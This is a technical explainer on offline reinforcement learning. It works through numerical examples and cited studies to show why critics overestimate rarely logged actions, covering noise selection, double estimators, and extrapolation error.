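# Why critics trained on concentrated offline data overestimate the advantage of rare actions

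## How a critic learns the value of actions from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. Many of its methods train two neural networks together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the actor chooses actions and is trained to favour those the critic scores highly. Usually the program alternates between acting and learning from the results. In offline reinforcement learning, both networks instead train on a fixed log of past decisions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give medicine, online teaching and customer services as fields suited to this approach, because a half-trained program that experiments on patients or students can do harm, while logs of normal operations are easy to obtain.

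Such logs are repetitive. A clinic with a standard treatment gives it to nearly every patient, so the exceptions leave few records. Critics trained on data like these tend to score the exceptions too highly, and the actor then shifts towards them. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that, in general, a learned policy may pick actions that are poorly represented in the dataset, the critic has to extrapolate their values, and the error spreads as training continues. Most published measurements of this error, though, concern actions with no records at all. Whether they apply to actions with a few records depends on why the critic goes wrong.

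### Return, value and advantage

At each step the program is in a state s (a description of the situation), takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s'. A policy π is a rule for choosing: it gives each action in each state a probability, π(a|s). The return is the sum of all rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

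G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Three quantities follow from it, all of them relative to a particular policy:

- Q(s,a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a], the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
- V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), the expected return from state s when the policy chooses the first action too.
- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage: how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

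V is the average of Q under the policy, so the advantages in a state average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). If one action the policy sometimes takes has a positive advantage, another must have a negative one.

A small example makes this concrete. A log holds 1,000 decisions made at a state S. In 990 of them somebody took a common action C, and in 10 somebody took a rare action R. Neither action pays anything at once. C leads to a state worth 10 and R leads to a state B worth 5, where "worth" means the V of that state. With γ = 0.9,

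Q(S,C) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(S,R) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The behaviour policy is the mixture of people and programs that made the logged decisions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates it by dividing the number of times the pair (s,a) occurs by the number of times s occurs. Here that gives 0.99 for C and 0.01 for R, so V(S) = 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 4.5 = 8.955. The advantage of C is 0.045, which is small because C has 99% of the weight in the average. The advantage of R is −4.455. R is worth half as much as C, and a good critic's estimates should reflect that difference.

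### One training step

The most direct way to estimate Q(s,a) is to add up the discounted rewards that the log shows after the action. This sum is a Monte Carlo return. It contains no guesswork, but Murphy notes that it varies a great deal from one trajectory to the next, because it sums many random rewards, and that it has to wait for the end of the episode. Most critics therefore use a bootstrapped update, which takes one recorded reward and lets the critic's own estimate stand in for everything after it. One step of actor-critic training runs like this:

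1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s') at random from the dataset.
2. For each transition, choose a next action a' and compute the target y = r + γ Q(s',a').
3. Change the critic's weights a little so as to reduce the average of (Q(s,a) − y)².
4. Change the actor's weights a little so as to raise the critic's value for the action that the actor would take in s.

Step 3 is ordinary regression, except that the label y comes partly from the network being trained. Practitioners usually hold y fixed while they adjust Q(s,a), and compute it from an older copy of the critic, which *RankQ* (2026) describes as a "lagged target critic used for stability". Step 4 needs no recorded outcome. Su (2021), in *The Least Restriction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as finding the actor weights that maximise the average of Q(s, π(s)), with the gradient passing through the critic into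 the actor. The states in that average come from the log, but the actions are chosen by the actor and need not appear there.

Jiang and Xie give the standard explanation for why a network trained on its own estimates can approach the true Q. The true Q is the only function that equals its own target at every state and action, and each full sweep of exact updates multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 1 within 22 sweeps. This guarantee requires each sweep to cover every state-action pair, and a fixed log almost never contains them all.

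### Which next action goes into the target

Step 2 leaves open where a' comes from, and the choice decides whose value the critic learns.

The simplest choice for the next action a' is the one recorded in the data. The critic then learns the value of the behaviour policy. Murphy calls this update SARSA, after the five items it uses (state, action, reward, state, action). In its original online form, the program that collects the data also chooses a'. With logged data, the pair (s',a') is in the log except where a trajectory breaks off, so the target seldom depends on the critic's estimate for an action that nobody tried.

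Using the actor's action instead gives the value of the actor's policy, which step 4 needs if the actor is to improve on the people who made the log. However, the actor may choose an action that no one has tried in s'. *SMAC* (2026) explains that the target then depends on the critic's prediction outside its data. If that prediction is too high, the target is too high as well, and the raised values push the policy further towards the same bad actions.

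The third option is to use the next action with the highest estimated value, so that y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s',a'). This is Q-learning, which aims to estimate the value of the best possible policy. Murphy notes that it can use transitions from any source, including old logs, and that with a table of values it converges if every state-action pair keeps recurring indefinitely. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) uses the same target for offline learning, where that condition fails. If actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, an algorithm cannot check every action to find the maximum, so the actor serves as an approximate maximiser and the last two options become nearly the same.

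### Common, rare and unseen actions

A dataset is concentrated when most of its state-action pairs lie in a small part of the space of possible pairs. Che pictures each pair as a dot in a feature space. The dots spread in all directions in good data but gather around a line in poor data, leaving the perpendicular direction uncovered. The smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix measures this coverage. The matrix is the average of φφᵀ over the data, where φ is the feature vector of a pair. In the two-action example, with one feature for C and one for R, the matrix has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01. It would be 0 without the ten records of R.

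That difference between 0.01 and 0 separates a rare action from an unseen one. A rare action appears only a few times in the data for a state or for states close to it. An unseen action, which many papers call "out-of-distribution", has no recorded example nearby. Jiang and Xie's ratio π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), the probability of an action under the policy being judged divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, reflects the same distinction. The ratio is about 1.01 for a policy that always takes C at S and 100 for one that always takes R. A ratio of 100 is bad but finite, and in principle more data of the same kind would be enough to estimate R's value. For an unseen action the division is by zero, and no amount of data from the same behaviour policy will help.

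Logs can be far more lopsided than 990 to 10. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated 2,000 decisions by an optimal investor choosing how much capital to hold. The investor settled near a steady level, so the log covered only 11 of the 4,795 feasible state-action pairs.

The literature often treats missing and rare actions as one category. Su defines "Rare Actions" as those that "are missing or appear only a little times", and then argues that the value of such an action stays at its random starting point because neither its reward nor its next state is known. This argument applies to missing actions but not to R. The log records R's reward (zero) and next state (B) ten times, so training does change Q(S,R). If the critic still gets R wrong, the cause must be something other than an untrained value.

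### What an inflated value does to the actor

Suppose the critic's estimate for B is 12 when the true value is 5. The bootstrapped target for R is then 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and Q(S,R) converges to 10.8.

| At state S | Common action C | Rare action R |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | 990 | 10 |
| True Q | 9 | 4.5 |
| True advantage | +0.045 | −4.455 |
| Critic's Q, with R inflated | 9 | 10.8 |
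| Advantage computed from that critic | −0.018 | +1.782 |

V(S), the critic's average value at S under the behaviour policy, rises only from 8.955 to 9.018 because R has a weight of one in a hundred. This change is easy to miss, even though the advantage of R has changed sign.

For an actor that takes R with probability p, this critic predicts an average return of 9 + 1.8p, but the true average is 9 − 4.5p. If the actor sets p through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, the gradient on the sigmoid's input is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two Q-values. At p = 0.01, the correct gap of −4.5 would lower p, but the inflated gap of +1.8 raises it. The gradient is 0.018 at that point and about 25 times as large when p reaches one half. If nothing else constrains the actor, it ends up taking R every time and earning 4.5, whereas the critic predicts 10.8 and the people in the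 log averaged 8.955.

Only the differences between action values matter for this. If the critic overvalued C and R by the same 6.3, every advantage would be correct and the actor would not change. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact by training an actor only to imitate the data and using the critic only to rank the actions the actor proposes. The critic's relative values therefore need to be accurate only for supported actions. This largely prevents unseen actions from being chosen, but R can still be chosen because a faithful imitator proposes it about once in every hundred draws, and a critic that ranks R above C will select it whenever it is proposed.

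The inflated value also raises the targets for earlier states, by an amount that depends on the choice of a'. Suppose a state leads to S with no reward. If the target uses recorded next actions, R is the next action one time in a hundred, and the average target is too high by 0.9 × 0.01 × 6.3, or about 0.06. If the target uses the highest-rated action, it is 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72 instead of the correct 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, an error of 1.62 from the same data.

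Online training would tend to correct this mistake. The actor would take R more often, arrive in B and collect rewards worth 5, and the new transitions would lower the estimates. Offline, as Su notes, the agent receives no corrective feedback. The log holds ten records of R however strongly the actor comes to favour it. A batch of 64 transitions from S contains 0.64 examples of R on average, and slightly more than half of such batches contain none. Once the actor takes R half the time, step 4 uses Q(S,R) for 32 of the 64 states in that batch, while step 3 still corrects it with fewer than one example on average.

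### Two meanings of "consistent"

Consistent updates do not imply that a critic's values are right, in either sense of "consistent", although people sometimes defend a critic by pointing to this consistency.

In the theoretical literature, a trained Q-function is Bellman-consistent if its values equal their own bootstrapped targets on every recorded transition. The gap between the two is the Bellman error. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows a small error, collects all the functions that meet this looser condition into a set, and uses the set to make a cautious estimate of each policy's value. Many different functions can meet the condition on the same data, so meeting it doesn't show that a function's values are correct.

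*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how far such a function can be from the true values. In its smallest example, there are two states, every reward is zero, and the dataset contains one transition, from the first state to the second. Every true value is therefore 0. Suppose Q is any number K at the first state and K/γ at the second, which the dataset never leaves. The target is 0 + γ × K/γ = K, so the Bellman error is zero even though the value at the first state is wrong by K. The paper proves that whenever the policy can reach a state-action pair missing from the dataset, some function has zero Bellman error on all the data and an arbitrarily large value error. This also matters for rare actions, because their targets can depend on unseen pairs. If the log in the two-action example stops on arrival at B, a critic with 12 at B and 10.8 for R fits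 all ten records of R. If the log had followed each visit to B through to the end, fitting the whole chain would have forced Q(S,R) back to about 4.5, subject to the sampling error of ten records.

The same group tested the point on five simulated robot tasks, estimating the value of a fixed expert policy from data collected by noisier versions of it. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, so it could adjust both sides of the equation. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, held the target fixed, as in step 3 above. On the humanoid robot with the noisiest data, the direct method reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, compared with 484 for fitted Q-evaluation. Its low training loss did not indicate an accurate critic, since its values were off by 63% of the average true value, compared with 10% for fitted Q-evaluation.

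A fixed target does not solve the problem. Rawat's 2026 simulation of the investor compared the same two approaches (with the highest-rated next action in the target) on the log that covered 11 pairs. The direct method's Bellman error was about 1,500 times lower, but the value errors over all feasible pairs were statistically indistinguishable, at 7.38 against 7.31. Fitted Q-evaluation does well when the network generalises sensibly to pairs missing from the data, but with 0.2% coverage it had very little to generalise from.

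A critic's loss is consistent in the everyday sense if it applies the same rule to every transition. The loss in step 3 does this, and so does the basic critic loss in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), which uses one formula for both a robot's own moves and the corrections of a person who occasionally takes over the controls while the robot learns online. The critic's accuracy still varies between actions. At S, an error of 6.3 on R adds 0.01 × 6.3², or about 0.40, to the average squared error, which is what an error of only 0.63 on C would add. If the critic stored a separate number for each action, this low weight would only slow the learning of R, because the loss for C would not affect R's value. A neural network does not keep the values separate, so fitting C can also change its estimate for R. Whatever the weighting, a loss that treats every transition alike will also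 fit a wrong target as closely as a right one.

### Four explanations for a value that is too high

The two-action example assumed that the critic overvalued R. This could happen in four main ways, which can operate together. The first is selection of noise. Ten records give a noisy estimate, and a procedure that looks for high values will tend to select upward errors. The second is missing data. R leads to B, and if the log holds few or no decisions made from B, the target for R rests on a guess. The third is the network's shared weights. The same parameters produce Q(S,C) and Q(S,R), so 990 updates towards 9 can also raise the value of R. The fourth is undeserved credit. R may be a mistake that someone later repaired, in which case the bootstrapped update credits R with the value of the repair. Teegavarapu and colleagues similarly warn that a single critic with a bonus for human takeovers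 would reinforce the actions that made the person step in.

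## First explanation: rare actions have noisy estimates, and learning selects the lucky ones

R can look good at S even if the network works perfectly, because its estimate rests on ten records, whose returns can be high by chance. If the discounted return after an action has standard deviation σ across records, the average of n records has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose σ is 6 for both actions in the two-action example. The standard error is then 6/√990 = 0.19 for C and 6/√10 = 1.90 for R. The estimate for C will nearly always fall between 8.6 and 9.4, while the estimate for R could easily fall between 0.7 and 8.3.

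*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same effect with a linear regression, whose fitted line approaches the true one as observations accumulate, but then applies the lesson mainly to actions absent from the log. The formula σ/√n fits rare actions better. It is undefined at n = 0, so the error for an unseen action must have another source.

These sampling errors are negative as often as positive. They cause overestimation only because training moves the actor toward actions whose values are too high and away from actions whose values are too low.

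### How often luck is enough

The estimate of R exceeds that of C only when sampling error closes the gap of 4.5 between their true values. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 1.91, so the gap is 2.36 standard errors, and normally distributed errors close it about 0.9% of the time. In those cases, the estimate of R averages 9.6, more than twice its true value, because only a very lucky sample puts R ahead of C.

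A single rare action is therefore a small risk, but a state may have many. Suppose S has 20 rare actions, each worth 4.5 and each with ten records. The chance that at least one of them is rated above C is 1 − (1 − 0.0091)²⁰, or about 17%. An actor that always takes the highest-rated action would earn about 8.24 on average, while the critic would predict 9.11.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) formalizes this argument for actions that are rare but present in the data. In its example, the best action always gives a reward of 1/2 and makes up most of the data. Each of the other actions gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of them appear once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one gave 1, and that action then has the highest average in the log. The paper proves that for any log size of at least 500 records, there is a problem of this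 kind in which the best action supplies about 91% of the data, yet picking the action with the highest average loses nearly 0.3 per decision, on rewards between 0 and 1. The problem may differ for each log size, so the theorem does not mean that more data never helps. For example, a hundred records of R instead of ten would cut its standard error to 0.6. But the theorem does show that a large log is not enough by itself, since it can still contain only one record each of many actions.

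### From the maximum to the double estimator

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the effect in Q-learning, where the target contains the highest estimated value in the next state. They were concerned with noise from the function approximator, not from small samples. They modelled each action's error as an independent draw from a uniform distribution between −ε and ε, which averages zero. If n actions have the same true value, the highest estimate exceeds it on average by

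c = ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

and the target for the previous state is too high by γc. With two actions c is a third of ε, and with 20 it is 0.9ε. The excess disappears if the error intervals of the best and second-best actions do not overlap, so noise does the most damage where actions are nearly equal.

Their bounds allow little noise. With five actions, a goal 60 steps away and a reward of 1 for reaching it, Q-learning can be expected to fail in their worst case once ε exceeds 0.00943. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. Even with their best approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With a less successful network, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1.

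The formula for c uses the same error width for every action. In concentrated data the widths differ by a factor of ten, and rare actions have the widest errors. The 20 rare actions at S are all worth 4.5, but the highest of their estimates averages about 8.0. C's estimate is reliably near 9, but any of the rare actions' estimates can exceed it by chance.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured how the bias changes with the number of actions. Every action gave a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the correct maximum was 0. After 10,000 updates the highest Q-learning estimate was above 0 in every setting, and it was higher with 80 actions than with 20. Because the total number of updates was fixed, having more actions also meant fewer updates for each, and the experiment cannot separate these two causes. They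 tend to occur together in a concentrated log.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gave the problem its standard statistical form and a way around it. If each action's average is an unbiased estimate, the expected value of the highest average is at least as large as the highest true value. This is related to the winner's curse in economics, where the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Van Hasselt's double estimator splits the records at random into halves A and B, picks the action with the highest average in A, and estimates that action's value from B. The luck that got the action chosen in A doesn't affect its average in B.

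In the two-action example, each half has five records of R. R has the higher estimate in half A about 4.8% of the time, more often than in the full log, because five records give a noisier estimate than ten. In those cases, half B's estimate of R is still 4.5 on average. The double estimate of the best value at S therefore averages 9 − 0.048 × 4.5 ≈ 8.79, slightly below the true 9. Van Hasselt proved that this estimate never exceeds the true maximum on average, and falls short whenever A sometimes picks an inferior action. Li and colleagues saw the shortfall grow with the number of actions, as the excess did for ordinary Q-learning.

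So the double estimator removes the inflation but can still choose the wrong action. Even so, van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning learned clearly better policies than Q-learning in a small grid world with very noisy rewards, although its estimate of the best value at the start was not much closer to the truth.

### When an actor does the selecting

In the actor-critic training described earlier, nobody takes a maximum over a list of actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that the actor's gradient step does the same job. Their proof compares two small updates to the same actor. One follows the critic's gradient, and the other follows the gradient of the true values, which is unknown in practice. For small enough steps:

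1. The critic's value for its own update is at least as high as its value for the true-gradient update.
2. The true value of the true-gradient update is at least as high as the true value of the critic's update.
3. If the critic does not underestimate the true-gradient update on average, then its value for its own update is at least as high as the true value of that update.

Because of a condition in step 3, the conclusion may not hold, at least for a while, if the critic's initial estimates are too low.

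To see whether this happened in practice, they trained DDPG, then a standard actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated walking robots for a million steps each. At intervals they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy, started from states in the stored data. The estimates were clearly higher than the returns on both robots. Using the smaller of two critics' estimates in the target greatly reduced the gap. In a separate run with a fixed policy, the estimates converged instead of diverging.

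The comparison took place during online training and covered whatever action the current actor chose, which might be common, rare or new. The chosen actions did get inflated values, but we cannot tell from this measurement how much of the inflation came from sampling noise, because the other three explanations also predict inflated values for actions an actor comes to favour.

The 2018 experiments also showed a practical limit of the double estimator. Using the current and target versions of one critic as the two estimators gave little improvement because they were too similar. Separately trained critics did better but still learned from the same stored data. In offline training, this shared data matters most for rare actions. If two critics learn from the same ten records of R, the same lucky records raise both estimates, so the second critic does little to correct the first.

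### How much of an apparent improvement is noise

Selection also distorts the critic's estimate of how much an update has gained. *ROAD* (2026), which studies agents that keep learning online after offline training, splits the improvement a critic predicts from a small policy update into a true part and a false part. With continuous actions, the true part grows with how steeply the real values change across actions, and the false part grows with how steeply the noise changes.

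The same split is easy to calculate for two actions. If the actor raises each action's probability in proportion to its estimated advantage, the predicted gain is proportional to the squared gap between the two estimates. On average, this squared gap equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise. At S this gives 4.5² + 1.91² = 20.25 + 3.64, so noise accounts for about 15% of the predicted gain. If R were worth 8 instead of 4.5, the gap would shrink to 1 and noise would account for 78%. As in Thrun and Schwartz's analysis, noise matters most when the actions' true values are close.

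### Small errors add up along a trajectory

A bias at one state passes into the targets of the states before it. If each state adds a bias of δ, the error at any state is δ plus γ times the error at the next one, and the total is

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

This is ten times δ at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times δ at γ = 0.99. At S, with 20 rare actions, the highest estimate exceeds 9 by about 0.11 on average. If every later state had the same overestimate, the error would build up to 1.1 at γ = 0.9 and 11 at γ = 0.99.

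Van Hasselt's roulette experiment shows both the accumulation and its effect on advantages. The player could walk away with nothing or choose from 170 bets, each losing about 5 cents per dollar on average. The discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 rounds, with every action updated in each round, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that declined more slowly, the estimates were about $9.60, still far too high.

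The bets differed by only 4 cents, so the error barely affected the choice among them. But it ruined the comparison with walking away, because the target for walking away contains no estimate of future value. Overestimating future value therefore raises an action's advantage only if the alternative's future value is overestimated less. Roulette also shows that overestimation doesn't require rare actions, since every bet had the same number of updates. Rarity increases the noise, the maximum turns noise into overestimation, and the bootstrapped target carries that error into later updates.

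### Noise under exponential weights

Many offline algorithms train the actor to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by exp(A(s,a)/τ), instead of following the critic's gradient. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high advantages. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this scheme as the basis of many state-of-the-art methods. The actor can choose only recorded actions, so it avoids unseen ones, but it can still choose R because R is in the log.

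The exponential function also gives more influence to positive errors, because an overestimate of 2 raises the weight by far more than an underestimate of 2 lowers it. If the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, it multiplies the average weight by exp(s²/2τ²). For R, s is 1.90, so at τ = 1 the factor is exp(1.8), or about 6. This raises R's average weight from the correct value of exp(−4.455) ≈ 0.012 to about 0.07. For C the factor is 1.02.

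Even after the sixfold increase, R's average weight is below C's, which is about 1.05. But this depends heavily on the temperature, and below about τ = 0.4, R's average weight exceeds C's. A few very lucky cases raise R's average, while in half of all cases its weight is no higher than it should be. An actor that trains on thousands of states like S will still encounter those few cases, and they contribute most of R's total weight.

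*Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) found this kind of sensitivity in Extreme Q-Learning, which uses exponential terms to learn both its values and its policy. The best temperature varied widely between tasks and datasets, and the paper identifies the temperature in those terms as a likely key source of the instability. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* proposes a modified exponential that falls to exactly zero below a cut-off. With a cut-off at an advantage of −2, a correct estimate would give R no weight, but noise would still push R's estimate above the cut-off about one time in ten.

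### Noise without selection

Sampling noise causes no average bias if nothing selects among the estimates. Over many logs of the same kind, the mean of ten Monte Carlo returns for R averages 4.5. A critic that learns the behaviour policy's value from recorded next actions has no maximum in its targets, so they do not select for lucky errors.

The same distinction matters in statistical theory. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an online algorithm that estimates transition probabilities from its own experience. The effect of errors in these estimates is easy to bound for a fixed value function, but the algorithm's value function also depends on past samples, so the usual bounds do not apply directly. One standard proof substitutes the optimal value function, which does not depend on the samples, then accounts for the difference between the two functions.

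This explanation can be tested. If it is right, the critic's error averaged over all the rare actions in a log should be about zero, with roughly half of the actions underestimated. Only the rare actions that the actor comes to prefer should be overestimated on average. If a critic overestimates nearly every rare action, including those that no policy favours, something other than selected noise is contributing to the error.

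Sampling noise alone would also rarely produce an error as large as the one supposed in the previous section, where the critic valued R at 10.8. The estimate would have to be 3.3 standard errors too high, which would happen in about one log in two thousand. Noise explains an occasional reversal, or frequent reversals when there are many rare actions, but it is a poor explanation for a critic that repeatedly prefers R by a wide margin on fresh logs.

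### Uncertain targets and heavy-tailed errors

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, places the main source of overestimation in the randomness of one-step targets. Transitions and rewards vary, and the actor keeps changing and exploiting small errors in the critic. Under some assumptions about the shape of the noise, the inflation that one update adds is at most

(γ/2α̃) × the expected largest variance among the next state's action values

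where α̃ is a temperature that is lower when the actor exploits the critic more fully. The formula has the same origin as the exponential weights. With a variance of 3.6 and a temperature of 1, the bound is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, and 1.8 is the exponent that multiplied R's weight by 6.

Özalp's algorithm predicts the mean and spread σ of each target, and subtracts βσ from the estimate. The effect of this penalty varied widely in online tests on nine simulated control tasks. On a hopping robot, the final score rose from 1,132 with β = 0 to 3,364 with β = 0.5, while on a lunar-landing task it fell from 266 to −78. The critic underestimated values when the penalty was too large.

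These results support the link between noise and inflation, but they don't apply directly to rare actions. Özalp measures the spread of individual outcomes, which does not shrink as records accumulate, while the error that lets R overtake C does shrink. If C and R have the same spread of 6, a penalty proportional to that spread lowers both values equally and leaves the advantage unchanged. Özalp rejects penalties based on a shortage of data because they discourage exploration, but that objection has little force when the log is fixed.

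The calculations so far assumed normal errors. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Q-Value Bias*, found errors with much heavier tails in four methods that train offline and then continue online. They measured the errors by subtracting Monte Carlo returns from the critics' estimates on the data collected online. The table gives the results for a simulated walking robot after 100,000 online steps, with standard deviations calculated from the reported variances. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and is 3 for a normal distribution.

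| Method | Mean error | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 55.1 | 109 | 8.54 |
| PEX | 78.8 | 146 | 8.48 |
| ENOTO | 6.1 | 123 | 9.00 |
| SO2 | 22.0 | 126 | 8.97 |

Individual errors in ENOTO range up to several hundred, even though their mean looks harmless. An actor trained to maximize value will tend to choose actions with errors near the top of that range, whatever the mean.

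Concentrated data can produce heavy-tailed errors even when the noise in each action's estimate is normal. If we pick a record at S at random, the error in the estimate for its action has a standard deviation of 0.19 in 99% of cases and 1.90 in the other 1%. This mixture has a kurtosis of about 76. But it is symmetric, whereas Guo and colleagues found the long tail on the positive side, so selection or some other one-sided cause must also have been present. They attribute the tail to the maximum in the target together with uneven distance from the offline data. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the error rose with that distance, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.44 under two measures of distance. That pattern concerns samples far from the log more than rare actions within it, and missing data would produce it too.

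### Critics that underestimate

Guo and colleagues also report that offline algorithms typically underestimate values on the data gathered during online fine-tuning, whereas methods designed for moving from offline to online training tend to overestimate them. Many offline algorithms deliberately lower the values of doubtful actions, so overestimation is not inevitable.

Selection that favours low estimates can push values down. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, studied online algorithms that use the smaller of two critics' estimates. They shrank the actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights and left the critics at full size. The critics' average values fell, the policies became less varied and performance dropped. Replacing the minimum with the mean or the maximum restored much of the lost performance, and on some tasks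 the small actor beat the full-sized one.

The evidence for underestimation comes from comparing the small actors' critics with those of full-sized actors, not with true returns. A small actor that performs worse also has lower true values, so part of the fall in estimated value may have been accurate. The recovery when the mean or maximum replaces the minimum is stronger evidence that the minimum was too pessimistic.

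If two critics had independent errors with a standard error of 1.90 for R, the smaller of their estimates would average about 3.4 instead of 4.5. For C, with a standard error of 0.19, the smaller estimate would average 8.9. Noise would then make the rare action look worse than it is, and a rare action that was truly better than C could be ranked below it.

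## Second explanation: rare actions lead to places the data does not cover

Sampling noise would raise R's estimate to 10.8 in about one log in two thousand. Missing data can raise it that high in almost every log. Extra records of R don't help, because the missing data is one step later, at state B. The critic needs a value for the action the actor would take there, and the log may contain no example of it.

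### Where the records run out

Suppose the people who made the log followed the usual practice 99% of the time in every state and did something else the other 1%. C took them to its next state 990 times, so the log should contain about ten examples of other actions there. The chance that it contains none is 0.99⁹⁹⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. R took them to B only ten times, so the chance that the log contains only the usual action at B is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

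An actor that departs from usual practice after C takes rare actions, whose estimates are noisy. If it departs after R, it takes unseen actions, for which the critic's estimates are only the network's extrapolation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a second difficulty, in addition to the selection of optimistic errors that also occurs in online learning.

### Extrapolation error

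Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error. It enters when a bootstrapped target uses a next pair (s',a') that is unlikely in the dataset or missing from it, so the definition covers both rare and unseen pairs. They give three related causes:

- Absent data. Without enough similar examples, the estimate for (s',a') can be arbitrarily bad.
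- Model bias. The log shows only some of the outcomes that an action can have, so the average over recorded next states differs from the true average.
- Training mismatch. The loss weights each pair by its frequency in the log, which may be far from the frequency with which the actor visits it.

Model bias and training mismatch affect R directly. If R led to B 95% of the time and to some disaster the other 5%, there would be about a 60% chance that ten records included no disaster. This model bias is another case of sampling error. Training mismatch arises because R's records get 1% of the weight in the loss at S, however often the actor takes R. R has ten records, so absent data can affect its estimate only through B.

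For a critic that stores a separate number for each pair, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup derive the error exactly. Let e(s,a) be the true value minus the learned one, p the true transition probabilities, p_D the frequencies in the log, and Q_D the learned values. Then

e(s,a) = Σ (p − p_D) × [r + γ Q_D(s',a')] + γ Σ p × e(s',a')

where the sums run over next states, and the policy's average over next actions a' is left implicit. The first term is the error that arises at the pair itself, because the log misrepresents where the action leads. The second is the error that the pair inherits from its successors. An inflated value makes e negative.

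They also prove that in a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result, the learned value of a policy is exact for every possible reward function if and only if the log contains every pair that the policy visits. One record of each pair is enough, so the critic needs only one of the ten records of R. Rarity does no harm by itself in such an environment, but the actor's next action does if the log has no record of it.

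### A wrong critic that fits every record

Suppose the log contains only one action at B, called D, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The actor chooses another action, E, which is not in the log. E would also give a reward of 5, so R is worth 4.5 whichever action follows it. But the critic estimates E's value at 12, so the target for R becomes 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

| State and action | Records | True Q | Critic's Q | Target | Bellman error |
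|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, C | 990 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| S, R | 10 | 4.5 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |
| B, D | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B, E | 0 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

R's advantage is again about +1.78, yet the Bellman error is zero on every recorded transition. The only non-zero Bellman error is at E, and it can't be measured from this data because E was never recorded.

If E really did yield 12, people who never tried it would have produced exactly the same log, and this critic would be right. So no calculation that uses only the recorded transitions, including a check of Bellman consistency, can distinguish this critic from a correct one. Following each visit to B to the end of the episode corrects the critic only if its targets use the next actions recorded in the log. If they use the actor's choice instead, the critic keeps its guess of 12.

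A guess as high as 12 does not require unusual luck. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out that extrapolation error has no built-in upward bias, but that maximisation introduces one. If B has 20 unseen actions, all worth 5, and the critic's guesses scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 3.75, the highest guess averages 12. Low guesses do no harm, because if the critic's guess for E is 2, the actor takes D instead and the target for R is correct.

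Sampling noise should leave about half of all rare actions underestimated. If missing data is the cause, most rare actions with poorly covered successors should instead be overestimated, including those that no policy favours. More records of R would not lower the estimate either. A thousand of them, all followed by D, would still give 10.8, with a smaller standard error.

### How the error spreads backwards

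Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, called the same phenomenon bootstrapping error and followed it through training. Let ζₖ(s,a) be the distance between the critic's estimate and the optimal value after k rounds of updates, and let δₖ(s,a) be the error the critic makes in fitting its target in round k. Then

ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s',a')]

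In each round, a pair's error is its own fitting error δ plus the discounted worst error among its successors. For R, δ is 0 and the worst error at B is 7, so R's error converges to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which equals 10.8 − 4.5. Kumar and colleagues expect δ to be large for unseen actions because training never reduces their errors directly.

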